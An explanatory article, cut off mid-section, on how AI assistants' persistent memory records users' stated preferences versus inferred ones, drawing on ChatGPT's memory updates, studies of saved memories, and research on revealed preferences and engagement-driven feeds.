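# Keeping stated preferences separate from inferred ones in an AI assistant's memory

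## Stated preferences, guesses and how an assistant remembers them

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a language model, a program that reads text and writes what should come next. The model works from its training and the text it receives, and on its own it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Persistent memory is information about a user that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Each stored item, such as "is vegetarian", is called a record.

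Persistent memory helps an assistant respect preferences that a user stated in earlier conversations. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, then asks in a later conversation what to have for dinner. An assistant without persistent memory might suggest chicken.

An AI assistant's memory can hold preferences the user stated and preferences the assistant inferred from what the user said, asked for or did. A user who says "I'm vegetarian" has settled the matter, but an assistant that infers this from a series of tofu recipes may be wrong. The two can look identical when stored as short sentences. Designers of memory systems therefore have to decide whether to record them separately, and how to track where each preference came from and how much to trust it.

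Dana, a hypothetical user, talks to an assistant with persistent memory over several months. She says "I'm vegetarian" while asking for a recipe and "I might cut back on coffee" in a chat about sleep. She asks for hotels under $120 a night for three trips, and for two of them she mentions that her employer caps her spending. She also uses the assistant to buy her brother a steakhouse voucher.

### From a conversation to a later answer

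The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a memory system into formation, evolution and retrieval. During formation, the system picks out information in a conversation that might be useful later. During evolution, it merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and discards items of little use. During retrieval, it selects the items relevant to a new request and formats them as text for the model.

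Mem0, a system built by Chhikara and colleagues, uses a language model to update its memory. Suppose Dana writes that she is vegetarian and asks what to cook tonight, and the assistant replies. Mem0 gives the model those two messages, the ten messages before them, and a summary of the conversation history. The model returns a list of candidate facts, which would include "is vegetarian". For each candidate, the system finds the ten stored records closest in meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. The model then compares the candidate with those records and decides whether to add a new record, update an old one with the extra detail, delete an old one that the new fact contradicts, or change nothing.

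When Dana asks about dinner a month later, the system searches the records again, this time for ones related to her question, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads before answering. A system need not do this every time. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for past context when that is likely to improve a response. Depending on the user's plan and region, the context can come from files and connected apps such as Gmail as well as earlier chats.

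Products differ in when they save memories. Claude saves individual topics during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, whereas its older design refreshed a summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT has moved the other way. Its first memory feature, from April 2024, saved memories only during a conversation and depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that composes a memory from many past chats, which the company added a year later and has since rebuilt.

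This kind of background writing often involves consolidation, in which a model rewrites conversations or older records into shorter memory. After every 50 new facts, for example, the system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) groups facts that are close in meaning and in time, and a language model merges each group into a single fact. The merged fact keeps the identifiers of the originals, so a developer can trace it back to them instead of having only the model's wording.

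Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, put the whole path into three lines of notation:

- *M* = *W*(*H*): a writing process *W* turns the history of conversations *H* into a memory *M*.
- *r* = *R*(*M*, *q*): given a new request *q*, a retrieval process *R* selects some records *r* from the memory.
- *y* ~ π(· | *q*, *r*): the language model π produces an answer *y* from the request and the selected records.

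The history *H* does not appear in the last line, so the model that answers Dana has only her current request and a handful of records. If the writing process has turned "I might cut back on coffee" into "avoids coffee", the word "might" is missing from *M* and so from *r*, and the answering model cannot recover it. Some systems are an exception because they store the conversations themselves and retrieve passages from them. In other systems, the writing process has to preserve any distinction between what a user said and what an assistant guessed.

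### What the user said, what the user did, and what the assistant concluded

A stated preference is one the user put into words. The standard example is "I'm vegetarian," which OpenAI also uses to illustrate a personal preference that ChatGPT should follow. A hedged statement is one the user marked as tentative. If Dana says "I might cut back on coffee," she is considering a plan, and she could drink four cups the next morning without contradicting herself.

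An observation records something the user did or asked for, without a conclusion about why, such as "asked for hotels under $120 on three trips". An inferred preference is one the user did not state but the assistant concluded from statements or observations, such as "prefers cheap hotels".

A model gets from a message to an inferred preference in two steps, which *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) calls hops. In the paper's example, Alice asks an assistant to help draft a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. On the first hop, the model extracts from the message that Alice wants to request sick leave. On the second, it infers her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, none of which she stated. It can make a plausible guess at these because it has learned a good deal about how workplaces run and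 how people write to their managers.

A mistake on the first hop is a misreading, which anyone can find by looking at the message again. The second hop can go wrong even when the model has read every message correctly, because the same behaviour usually has several explanations. Dana did make three hotel requests, but her employer's cap accounts for two of them, which leaves only one as evidence that she likes to spend little. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to be able to reply "I only asked you one time" to this kind of error, an inference that had turned a one-off request into an ongoing habit.

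*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns about people by watching their screens and makes the same division. The system treats observations, such as screenshots, as factual records and keeps them separate from "propositions", which are its guesses about the user. Several observations can support one proposition, and one observation can support several propositions. For example, Dana's request for a cheap hotel in Leeds might support both "prefers cheap hotels" and "travels to Leeds for work".

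The line between stated and inferred preferences is not always clear. A model that shortens "I don't eat meat" to "is vegetarian" also assumes that the user doesn't eat fish. OpenAI lists "I live near San Francisco" under implicit preferences, reasoning that the user should get local suggestions. The user stated where they live, but their preference for local options is inferred, which is safe in most conversations. Many inferences are similarly safe, and an assistant that made none would be tiresome to use.

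### Saved without asking is not the same as guessed

Whether the user asked for a record doesn't determine whether its content goes beyond what the user said. Both companies' help pages encourage sorting records by whether the user requested them, because they describe two ways of saving. ChatGPT stores details that the user explicitly asks it to remember and others that it saves as useful context, and Claude likewise saves things on its own or when the user says "remember this". If Dana says "I'm vegetarian" and the assistant silently stores "Dana said she is vegetarian", the record is a faithful quotation even though she didn't ask for it. If she says "remember what you've worked out about my taste in hotels", she has asked for the record, but its content is a guess.

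Data from real accounts show that ChatGPT often saves what users have told it without being asked to. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found that 96% of the ChatGPT memories they examined had no explicit request behind them, yet a language model acting as judge rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased. At least 73% were therefore both unrequested and rated as close to the user's words. So when Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report that ChatGPT "implicitly extracted" over 95% of the entries in a larger collection, they mean that it saved those entries without being asked, not that all of them were guesses.

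Guesses do get into memory, though. One user in the first study wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That may well be true, but the user may have been making a playlist for someone else.

### What a record can carry besides its claim

Four further terms describe what a memory can store alongside a claim about the user.

A record's **provenance** is who said or did what, when, and what the assistant concluded from it. "Is vegetarian" comes from Dana's own sentence in a conversation about recipes, while "prefers cheap hotels" comes from three requests and a conclusion she never stated. Quoting the user helps but does not guarantee that the claim is right. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract preferences from real conversations and required it to quote supporting evidence from the user's messages. They still had a second model, from a different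 family, check each preference for overstatement.

**Confidence** is how likely the assistant thinks a record is to be true, given the evidence for it. Shaikh and colleagues attach a number between 0 and 1 to every proposition. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the proposition that the user is invited gets 1.0, and the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4, because nothing on the screen refers to a suit and the user may already have one. Confidence depends on more than whether the user stated the preference. Thirty consistent choices can support a guess well, and a remark from three years ago may no longer hold.

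**Scope** is the set of situations and people a preference applies to. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that writes scope into each record. In one example, a vegetarian preference belongs to the user's partner, so it matters when the user orders for two but should not affect what the user orders for lunch alone. In another, an instruction to include oat milk in one delivery is weak evidence about the next. *HabitusMem* also notes that a gift for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste, and Dana's steakhouse voucher is that kind of purchase.

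**Status** is whether a record is active, replaced by a later one, or withdrawn by the user. If Dana starts eating fish, "eats fish but no meat" replaces "is vegetarian". If she tells the assistant to stop mentioning her coffee, she withdraws the record about it. Lu and colleagues distinguish these cases because a withdrawal restricts the use of a claim "without making it false". A system that deletes the old entry in both cases keeps no record of which one occurred.

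### Two memories of Dana

Two assistants might remember the same months of conversation differently. One keeps statements, observations and guesses apart, while the other reduces everything to short claims about the user.

| What happened | Memory that keeps the kinds apart | Memory that merges them |
|---|---|---|
| Dana says "I'm vegetarian" | Stated: is vegetarian | Is vegetarian |
| Dana says "I might cut back on coffee" | Stated, tentative: might cut back on coffee | Avoids coffee |
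| Dana asks for hotels under $120 on three trips, two of them under her employer's cap | Observed: the three requests, with the cap noted on two. Guessed, low confidence: may prefer cheaper hotels when she pays herself | Prefers cheap hotels |
| Dana buys a steakhouse voucher for her brother | Observed: bought the voucher as a present for her brother | Likes steak |

Each wrong entry in the right-hand column leaves out a specific detail. "Avoids coffee" leaves out the hedge, which showed that Dana had not decided. "Likes steak" leaves out the brother. "Prefers cheap hotels" leaves out the employer's cap. If she asks for somewhere special to stay on her anniversary, the assistant may offer her budget options, and neither she nor the model will be able to tell from the record that most of the evidence came from her employer's rules.

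The one correct entry in that column is in trouble too. "Is vegetarian" now sits next to "likes steak" in the same form, with nothing to show that Dana said one and the assistant guessed the other. A model that retrieves both before suggesting a restaurant has to sort out the conflict by itself. A system that works like Mem0 might never get that far. When "likes steak" arrived as a candidate fact, the lookup could well return "is vegetarian" as a related record, and the model could read the pair as a contradiction and delete the older one. A guess about a birthday present would then have erased something Dana said outright. (A second version of Mem0, which stores memory as a graph of linked facts, marks outdated links as invalid and keeps them, so the damage there would at least be reversible.)

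The memory in the middle column still contains a useful guess. If Dana plans a holiday at her own expense, the assistant can start with mid-priced hotels. Because the guess is labeled as a guess, the assistant also has a reason to ask whether she has a budget in mind.

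## What today's assistants record about their users

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice in just over two years. The first version, from April 2024, kept a list of short notes. In April 2025, the company added a background process that draws on past chats. On June 4, 2026, it began releasing Dreaming V3. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026), this version uses a single background process to do the work of both earlier systems. In OpenAI's tests, memory became much more useful over that time. Claims about a user have also become harder to trace back to something the user said.

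### From a list of notes to a written profile

OpenAI called the notes saved memories. ChatGPT could use a tool named "bio" to write, change or delete an entry during a conversation. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* gives "User is learning Python." as an example of the harmless notes active users will probably find in their own lists. OpenAI now compares this version to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date. For example, an entry about an upcoming trip stayed the same after the trip was over.

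Data from real accounts show that ChatGPT wrote nearly all the entries in its memory list without an explicit request, and that some were guesses. It wrote every entry in the same style, so the wording didn't distinguish guesses from users' statements. These findings contradict The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, which describes the 2024 feature as saving only what users explicitly told it to save, and Tech Times, which describes the entries as facts that a user had stated or confirmed.

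Still, Dash and colleagues could trace each saved entry in the exported accounts they studied to the user's message just before it, using a link in the data. Anyone with the export could compare the entry "User likes Nirvana" with the request "Give me bands like Nirvana" and see that the entry went further than the request.

The 2025 version, which OpenAI calls Dreaming V0, let ChatGPT use information from past chats that was not on the saved list. Users had one switch for saved memories and another for chat history. The switches separated information by how ChatGPT had gathered it, not by whether the user had stated it or ChatGPT had inferred it. The saved list could therefore include guesses, and ChatGPT's answers could use a user's exact words gathered by the background process.

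Dreaming V3 replaces the list of separate facts with a prose profile, which The Decoder describes as divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that the system relies less on facts that users explicitly asked it to keep. Because the categories sort information by subject, a profile of Dana might include the sentence "Dana is a vegetarian who travels often and favours budget hotels", which combines a statement by Dana, an observation and a guess. The system draws on many conversations at once, so such a sentence may not come from any single message.

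The system also updates memories that have gone out of date. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends. Without the update, the assistant might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has left. But the user stated only a plan, so unless a later chat mentions the trip, the system is inferring from the date that the user went. If the user never went, the new memory is false, whereas the old one would only have been out of date. A more careful revision would be "planned to go to Singapore in July 2026", which would also stop the restaurant recommendations.

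OpenAI gives users two ways to inspect ChatGPT's newer memory. A summary page shows the highlights of what ChatGPT remembers and lets users correct or dismiss details. There is also memory sources, a feature released earlier alongside the model GPT-5.5 Instant. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, it shows the information ChatGPT used to personalise a particular answer. This restores some of the lost provenance. If Dana gets a list of budget hotels because of an old chat about a work trip, she can trace the mistake to that chat. Tech Times reports that OpenAI acknowledges the summary page may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers, so a guess could affect Dana's answers without appearing there.

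### What OpenAI counts as a preference

OpenAI sorts preferences into three kinds:

- **Instructions for how ChatGPT should respond**, such as "don't bring up Stan again".
- **Personal preferences or constraints**, such as "I'm vegetarian".
- **Implicit preferences that shape what is relevant**, such as a preference for local options in someone who says "I live near San Francisco".

Each of OpenAI's examples, even the implicit one, begins with something the user said. None shows ChatGPT inferring a preference from a pattern of requests, such as Dana's three hotel searches. Such a preference could presumably count as implicit too, in which case the label would cover both nearly certain inferences and shaky ones.

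In an OpenAI demonstration, a user asks ChatGPT for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT already has information "from past travel planning" that the user enjoys wildlife photography and prefers hotels with strong air conditioning and quiet dinners over crowded bars. ChatGPT says it will plan the trip around the user's "known constraints". It advises against street-food centres on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating" and calls the user's air-conditioning requirement unusually strict.

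The itinerary is far more useful than the generic one that OpenAI shows beside it. It includes a bird park and a night safari for the photographer, and leaves out a beach resort that would probably have bored them. But the answer words all the "known constraints" with the same confidence, so a reader cannot tell which ones the user stated. The user may have written "I hate eating alone at a packed counter", or they may have turned down two noisy restaurants on one trip and ChatGPT may have supplied the reason.

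In another of OpenAI's demonstrations, ChatGPT handles an assumption better by stating it. A user back from Singapore asks for takeaway places that are still open, and ChatGPT replies that it will use Portola Valley, in California, "as the starting point". If the user is in Chicago, they can see the mistake in the first line and correct it. The reply shows that the recommendations depend on the location, but doesn't explain where the location came from.

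### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context into later chats, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. To test the first, the company gives the model a prompt that it can answer well only by recalling a fact about the user, such as which underwater camera they own, and scores whether the answer uses that fact correctly. To test the second, it might check whether the meal ideas suggested to a vegetarian user are vegetarian. To test the third, it uses questions whose right answer changes with time, such as a request for takeaway food after a trip.

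The Decoder reports most of the scores. The 2025 figure for preferences comes from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*, and the 2024 figure for staying current comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*.

| OpenAI's aim | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and Dreaming V0 | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
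| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

ChatGPT's original memory system followed the user's preferences in fewer than a third of the tests, and the current one does so in about seven out of ten. Staying current improved most, from fewer than one success in ten to three in four. The background process evidently made the memory work better, which matters a great deal to someone who has told ChatGPT several times that they don't eat meat.

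None of the three aims covers whether ChatGPT marks a guess as a guess. Suppose one system stores "said she is vegetarian" and another stores "is vegetarian" after noticing several tofu recipes. If the user is vegetarian, both systems can produce the right meal plan and get the same score, even though the second guessed from weaker evidence. A false guess may also go unnoticed, since it lowers the score only if a test question touches on it.

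The scores could even favour overconfidence. If a record is old or doubtful, an assistant might sensibly ask, "Are you still vegetarian, or shall I include fish?", but a test that checks the answer for vegetarian dishes might count that as a failure. Testing whether an assistant separates stated preferences from inferred ones would take a different kind of case. The history could contain Dana's three requests for cheap hotels, two of which included her employer's cap, and the prompt could ask for somewhere to stay on her anniversary. A good answer would either ignore the low budget or ask about it.

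### What ChatGPT saved for 65 people

The best public evidence on how often ChatGPT's records go beyond what users said comes from Dash and colleagues. They collected chat histories from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The donors got their histories by using their right under European data protection law to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Sixty-five of the donors had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total. In the conversations that produced those entries, about one user message in eleven led ChatGPT to save something.

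Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request. The researchers found these by searching the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". This search would miss requests worded differently, but probably not enough of them to change the overall result. In a quick exploratory analysis of a larger set of 12,112 entries from 766 users, Garimella found signs of a request behind only 0.6%.

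ChatGPT saved the other 96% unasked, but that does not make them guesses. To find out how closely the entries matched what users had said, Dash and colleagues gave each one to a language model, GPT-4o, along with the user's history, and asked how well the history supported it:

| GPT-4o's rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, or paraphrased and summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
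| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

GPT-4o rated almost a quarter of the entries, roughly 470, as going beyond a restatement of what the user had said. These entries vary a good deal in how much they add. One user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy during the day, and ChatGPT saved that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". GPT-4o rated this as logically inferred, and few people would object. It rated another entry, "User likes Nirvana", as only weakly supported.

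A low rating does not always mean that ChatGPT guessed badly. In one case, a user asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o rated the entry as unsupported, but the researchers had not shown it the uploaded files, which may well have contained the name. Some ratings may also be too generous, because the "full history" that GPT-4o saw included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier. If ChatGPT guessed that a user liked Nirvana and later saved a similar entry, the first guess could count as support for the second.

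That second problem probably did not distort the overall result much. When the researchers repeated the exercise using only the user's messages from the same conversation, without stored memories, the average rating was 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.25 with the full history. The average fell to 3.4 when GPT-4o saw only the message that had triggered the entry, which suggests that ChatGPT often combined details from several messages. Two of the researchers also rated 50 entries themselves and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

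The paper's abstract gives a more flattering figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded in user context". But this figure is the average fraction of words in each memory that also appear somewhere in the user's history, not a share of memories. Dash and colleagues give the average as 0.835 in a workshop version of the paper.

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether a record is faithful. If a user writes "I do not eat meat", the entry "I do eat meat" has perfect overlap and the opposite meaning. "Nirvana" appears in both the request for similar bands and the entry that reads too much into it. Overlap also tends to rise as the history gets longer, because a few months of chats will contain most common words. When the researchers compared entries with only the triggering message, the average overlap was 47%, and it reached 84% only with the full history. GPT-4o's ratings have their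 own weaknesses, but they at least assess whether the user's words support the claim.

Even the 77% figure is limited evidence about preferences, because it covers everything ChatGPT saved, including names, jobs and projects. One entry that GPT-4o rated as directly stated, for example, records that the user "has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". The researchers separately labelled 781 entries, about 38% of the total, as recording a desire, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals, but they did not report how well the history supported those entries. Preferences may be less well supported than the average entry, since a taste is harder to interpret correctly than a job title is to copy. Garimella had a language model label each of the 12,112 entries as stated or inferred but did not publish the totals, which would be a useful check.

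An assistant can also confuse the user's preferences with other people's. In Garimella's analysis, about 6% of the entries contained identifying details about people other than the user, such as children, partners and colleagues. An assistant that stores such details has to keep track of whose preference is whose. ChatGPT might correctly record that a user's daughter is vegan but then suggest vegan restaurants for the user's business lunch.

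### What the older data leave out

Both analyses cover only saved entries, not the information that ChatGPT draws from chat history in the background, so they cannot show how much of a Dreaming V3 profile is guesswork. The share could be higher than in saved entries, because a process that reads many conversations has more chances to find patterns and explain them wrongly, or lower, because it has more evidence. For example, it could detect that Dana mentioned her employer's cap on two of her three trips, which a tool that writes a note in the middle of one conversation would miss.

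An experiment by Dash and colleagues gives some idea of how much more a broader memory could hold. They taught language models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, using a small number of real entries as examples. Then they had the models write a memory for users' messages in general, including the many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. To measure how much this added, they compared the new memories *Y* with ChatGPT's originals *X*:

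IG(*Y* | *X*) = 1 − (1/|*Y*|) Σ *s*(*y*)

Here the sum runs over every *y* in *Y*, and *s*(*y*) is the largest value of max(0, cos(*e*(*y*), *e*(*x*))) over all *x* in *X*.

The calculation matches each new memory *y* to the original *x* closest to it in meaning, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings *e*. It then averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1. A score of 0 means that every new memory has an exact counterpart among the originals, and a score near 1 means that almost none do.

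The new memories scored between 0.41 and 0.46 against the originals, while the originals scored about 0.1 against the new memories. The new set was larger, covering nearly everything in the original set and adding a good deal. The share of entries about a user's mental life, such as desires, beliefs and emotions, rose from 52% to between 55% and 59%. The models only approximate how ChatGPT saves memories, and OpenAI's background process does not have to save something from every message. But the result suggests that ChatGPT's saved list left out much of what a system could record from the same chats, including personal material that is easy to misread.

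### Told and guessed in other assistants

Other companies' assistants also combine what users tell them with what they pick up on their own. Claude, like ChatGPT, saves some details without being asked. When Microsoft added memory to its consumer Copilot in April 2025, it said the assistant would learn users' likes and dislikes and details such as a dog's name. The user has to mention the dog's name somewhere for Copilot to learn it, but Copilot could infer a dislike of horror films from a few rejected suggestions.

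When Meta announced memory for Meta AI in January 2025, it used a stated preference as its example. The assistant suggests an omelette, the user replies that they are vegan, and the assistant remembers this for later recipes. Meta also described recommendations based on the home location in a user's Facebook profile and on videos they had recently watched. The user entered the location, while Meta observed the viewing history. An interest in the subject of the videos is a guess, since people also watch videos because a friend sent them or because the app played them next.

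In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets its assistant Gemini draw on a user's other Google services, including Gmail and Google Photos. At the launch, Google gave an example of a mistaken guess. Gemini might find hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course and conclude that they love golf, when they go there only because of their son. The photos are accurate, just as Dana really did buy a steakhouse voucher, but the assistant infers the wrong reason. Google suggested telling Gemini "I don't like golf", but a user can correct the guess this way only after finding out about it.

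## Reasons for and against keeping the two apart

A designer deciding how an assistant should remember Dana has three broad policies to choose from:

- **Separate stores.** The assistant keeps what Dana said in one place and what it concluded about her in another. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system of this kind. It holds facts tied to a source apart from inferences that it can revise, so a wrong inference cannot alter the facts.
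- **One store with labels.** All the records sit together, and each has fields for details such as its provenance and status. The system that Lu and colleagues built is close to this.
- **A merged profile.** A model rewrites everything into one description of the user, as ChatGPT now does. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, trained a small model to maintain such a profile in about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words.

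Storing stated and inferred preferences separately, or labeling each one, preserves the difference between what the user said and what the assistant guessed. A merged profile usually loses it. Most of the arguments below are about whether that difference is worth preserving.

### Different mistakes need different repairs

An assistant needs to know whether a preference was stated or inferred to decide how to check it. A stated preference can be wrong because the user was joking, wanted to make a good impression or has since changed their mind. If Dana's "I'm vegetarian" looks doubtful, the assistant can ask her whether it still holds. An inferred preference can be wrong even if the user was sincere and consistent, so if "prefers cheap hotels" looks doubtful, the assistant can go back to the three requests and look for another reason for them.

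Jiang and colleagues show some ways guesses go wrong. They wrote conversations for 1,000 invented users, who mostly revealed their preferences in passing, for example in an email they wanted polished. Six OpenAI models, the newest from the GPT-5 family, then answered questions that depended on those preferences. The models were right 49% of the time when a preference fitted the stereotype of someone like the user, 42% when it was neutral and 33% when it went against the stereotype. They did worst, at 17.5%, when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from other people's. Newer models may well score higher, but the pattern suggests that a model fills gaps with what similar people tend to want. There is less need for this when the user has said what they want.

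One objection to separating the two is that people misreport their preferences. *Nudging to donate organs* cites research in which most consumers said they would stop buying a brand if its maker used child labour, but significantly fewer did so. Dana might likewise say that she buys only fair-trade coffee and then order whatever is cheapest. An assistant therefore has good reason not to treat her statements as certain, but that doesn't mean it should merge them with guesses. If it keeps both her remark and her orders, it can notice the conflict, which a merged entry such as "likes affordable, ethical coffee" would hide.

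### Whether people know what they want

Users also have special authority over their own preferences, because what a person wants is partly for them to decide. If Dana says she wants to drink less coffee, a long record of coffee orders doesn't prove her wrong, and may be the reason she said it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone learning a new subject who keeps asking for direct answers. An assistant that followed the pattern would keep giving direct answers, while one designed to help the person learn might give hints.

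Economists have often taken the opposite view, that people's choices are better evidence than their words. A revealed preference is one that an observer works out from what a person chooses, as opposed to what they say. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with "normative" ones, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that the two are the same. The paper accepts this for a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but lists five conditions that tend to drive them apart:

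- The person accepts a default instead of actively choosing.
- The decision is complicated.
- The person has little experience of the consequences.
- Someone is marketing one of the options.
- The costs and benefits arrive at different times.

Defaults can have a very large effect on what people choose. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Someone who inferred a taste for saving from these choices would mostly have been measuring the effect of the default. An assistant runs the same risk if it suggests a hotel, Dana accepts, and it records that she likes that sort of hotel.

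Timing can make a sincere person contradict themselves. Suppose someone gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. They are considering a task that costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period afterwards. Viewed well in advance, both the cost and the benefit get half weight, so the task is worth doing:

−½(4) + ½(6) = 1

When the moment comes, the cost gets full weight and the task no longer looks worthwhile:

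−4 + ½(6) = −1

The person therefore plans to do the task and then doesn't. If Dana plans to cut back on coffee and fails in the same way, her orders will show only the failures.

Beshears and colleagues argue that self-reports should have "some standing", since it would be strange to work out what someone wants without considering their own view. They do not conclude that self-reports are reliable. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues also suggest trusting people's choices more when they report being confident in them. An assistant can compare statements with behaviour in these ways only if it has kept the two separate.

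*How people know their risk preference* describes how people infer their own preferences from their experiences, which is roughly what an assistant does from chats. Self-knowledge therefore doesn't rely on an inner access that an assistant lacks. Dana has far more experiences to go on, including all the trips she planned without the assistant.

### When more use does not mean more benefit

Behaviour can mislead even a system designed only to help. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

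In their model, a user looks through a series of items such as posts or videos. The user has two "selves", an impulsive one and a thoughtful one, and the paper counts only the thoughtful self's benefit as the user's real benefit. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the thoughtful self is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
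- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful self wants to continue.
- *p* is the probability that an item leads the impulsive self to carry straight on to the next one, whatever the thoughtful self wants.

A visit has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* per item. In the second, the thoughtful self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and the user loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives:

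- Expected length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure would be negative, the user stays away. The table works through three cases with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
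| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of the visit, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other reduces it to zero. A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot distinguish between the two changes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how hard its content is to stop consuming, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. If the content were any harder to stop consuming, the user would quit the platform altogether.

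Asking an assistant for a hotel takes more thought than scrolling to another video, so the gap between what users do and what they want may be smaller with assistants than with video feeds. But it will not always be small. If someone asks for celebrity gossip every night at 1 a.m., the memory entry "asked for gossip on 20 nights" records the habit without assuming they are glad of it, as "loves gossip" would.

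### A feed built from what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared stated preferences with inferred ones on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting what the user would engage with. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

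The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the recent tweets varied), and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues point out that, in Twitter's own tests, the algorithm kept people on the site longer. So, at least for politics, what people said they wanted differed from what held their attention.

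The researchers then built a third feed for each user. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, then kept the top ten out of about twenty. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter selected.

The feed based on stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Using stated preferences could therefore have the drawback of showing people more of what they already believe.

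This part of the study was exploratory, and with only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to opponents greatly reduced such hostility without showing users more from their own side.

Later work on the same platform, now called X, found a similar gap. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that compared 715 users' stated values with their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to show users posts that conflicted with their values than posts that matched them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and the resulting order of posts had no correlation with the engagement-based order. Ziv Epstein, the first author of the 715-user study, warns that ranking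 by stated values could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes.

These costs count against using preferences in a way that always gives statements priority. A designer can record statements separately and still decide that an assistant asked for a news summary should include views the user dislikes. In fact, the tie-breaking variant depended on having users' stated preferences as a separate input, to which the researchers could add another goal.

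### Which predicts better

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls explicitly stated preferences highly informative but sparse, which is why systems rely on inferred ones. If behaviour also predicts what users want better than their own descriptions do, the case for giving stated preferences priority looks weaker.

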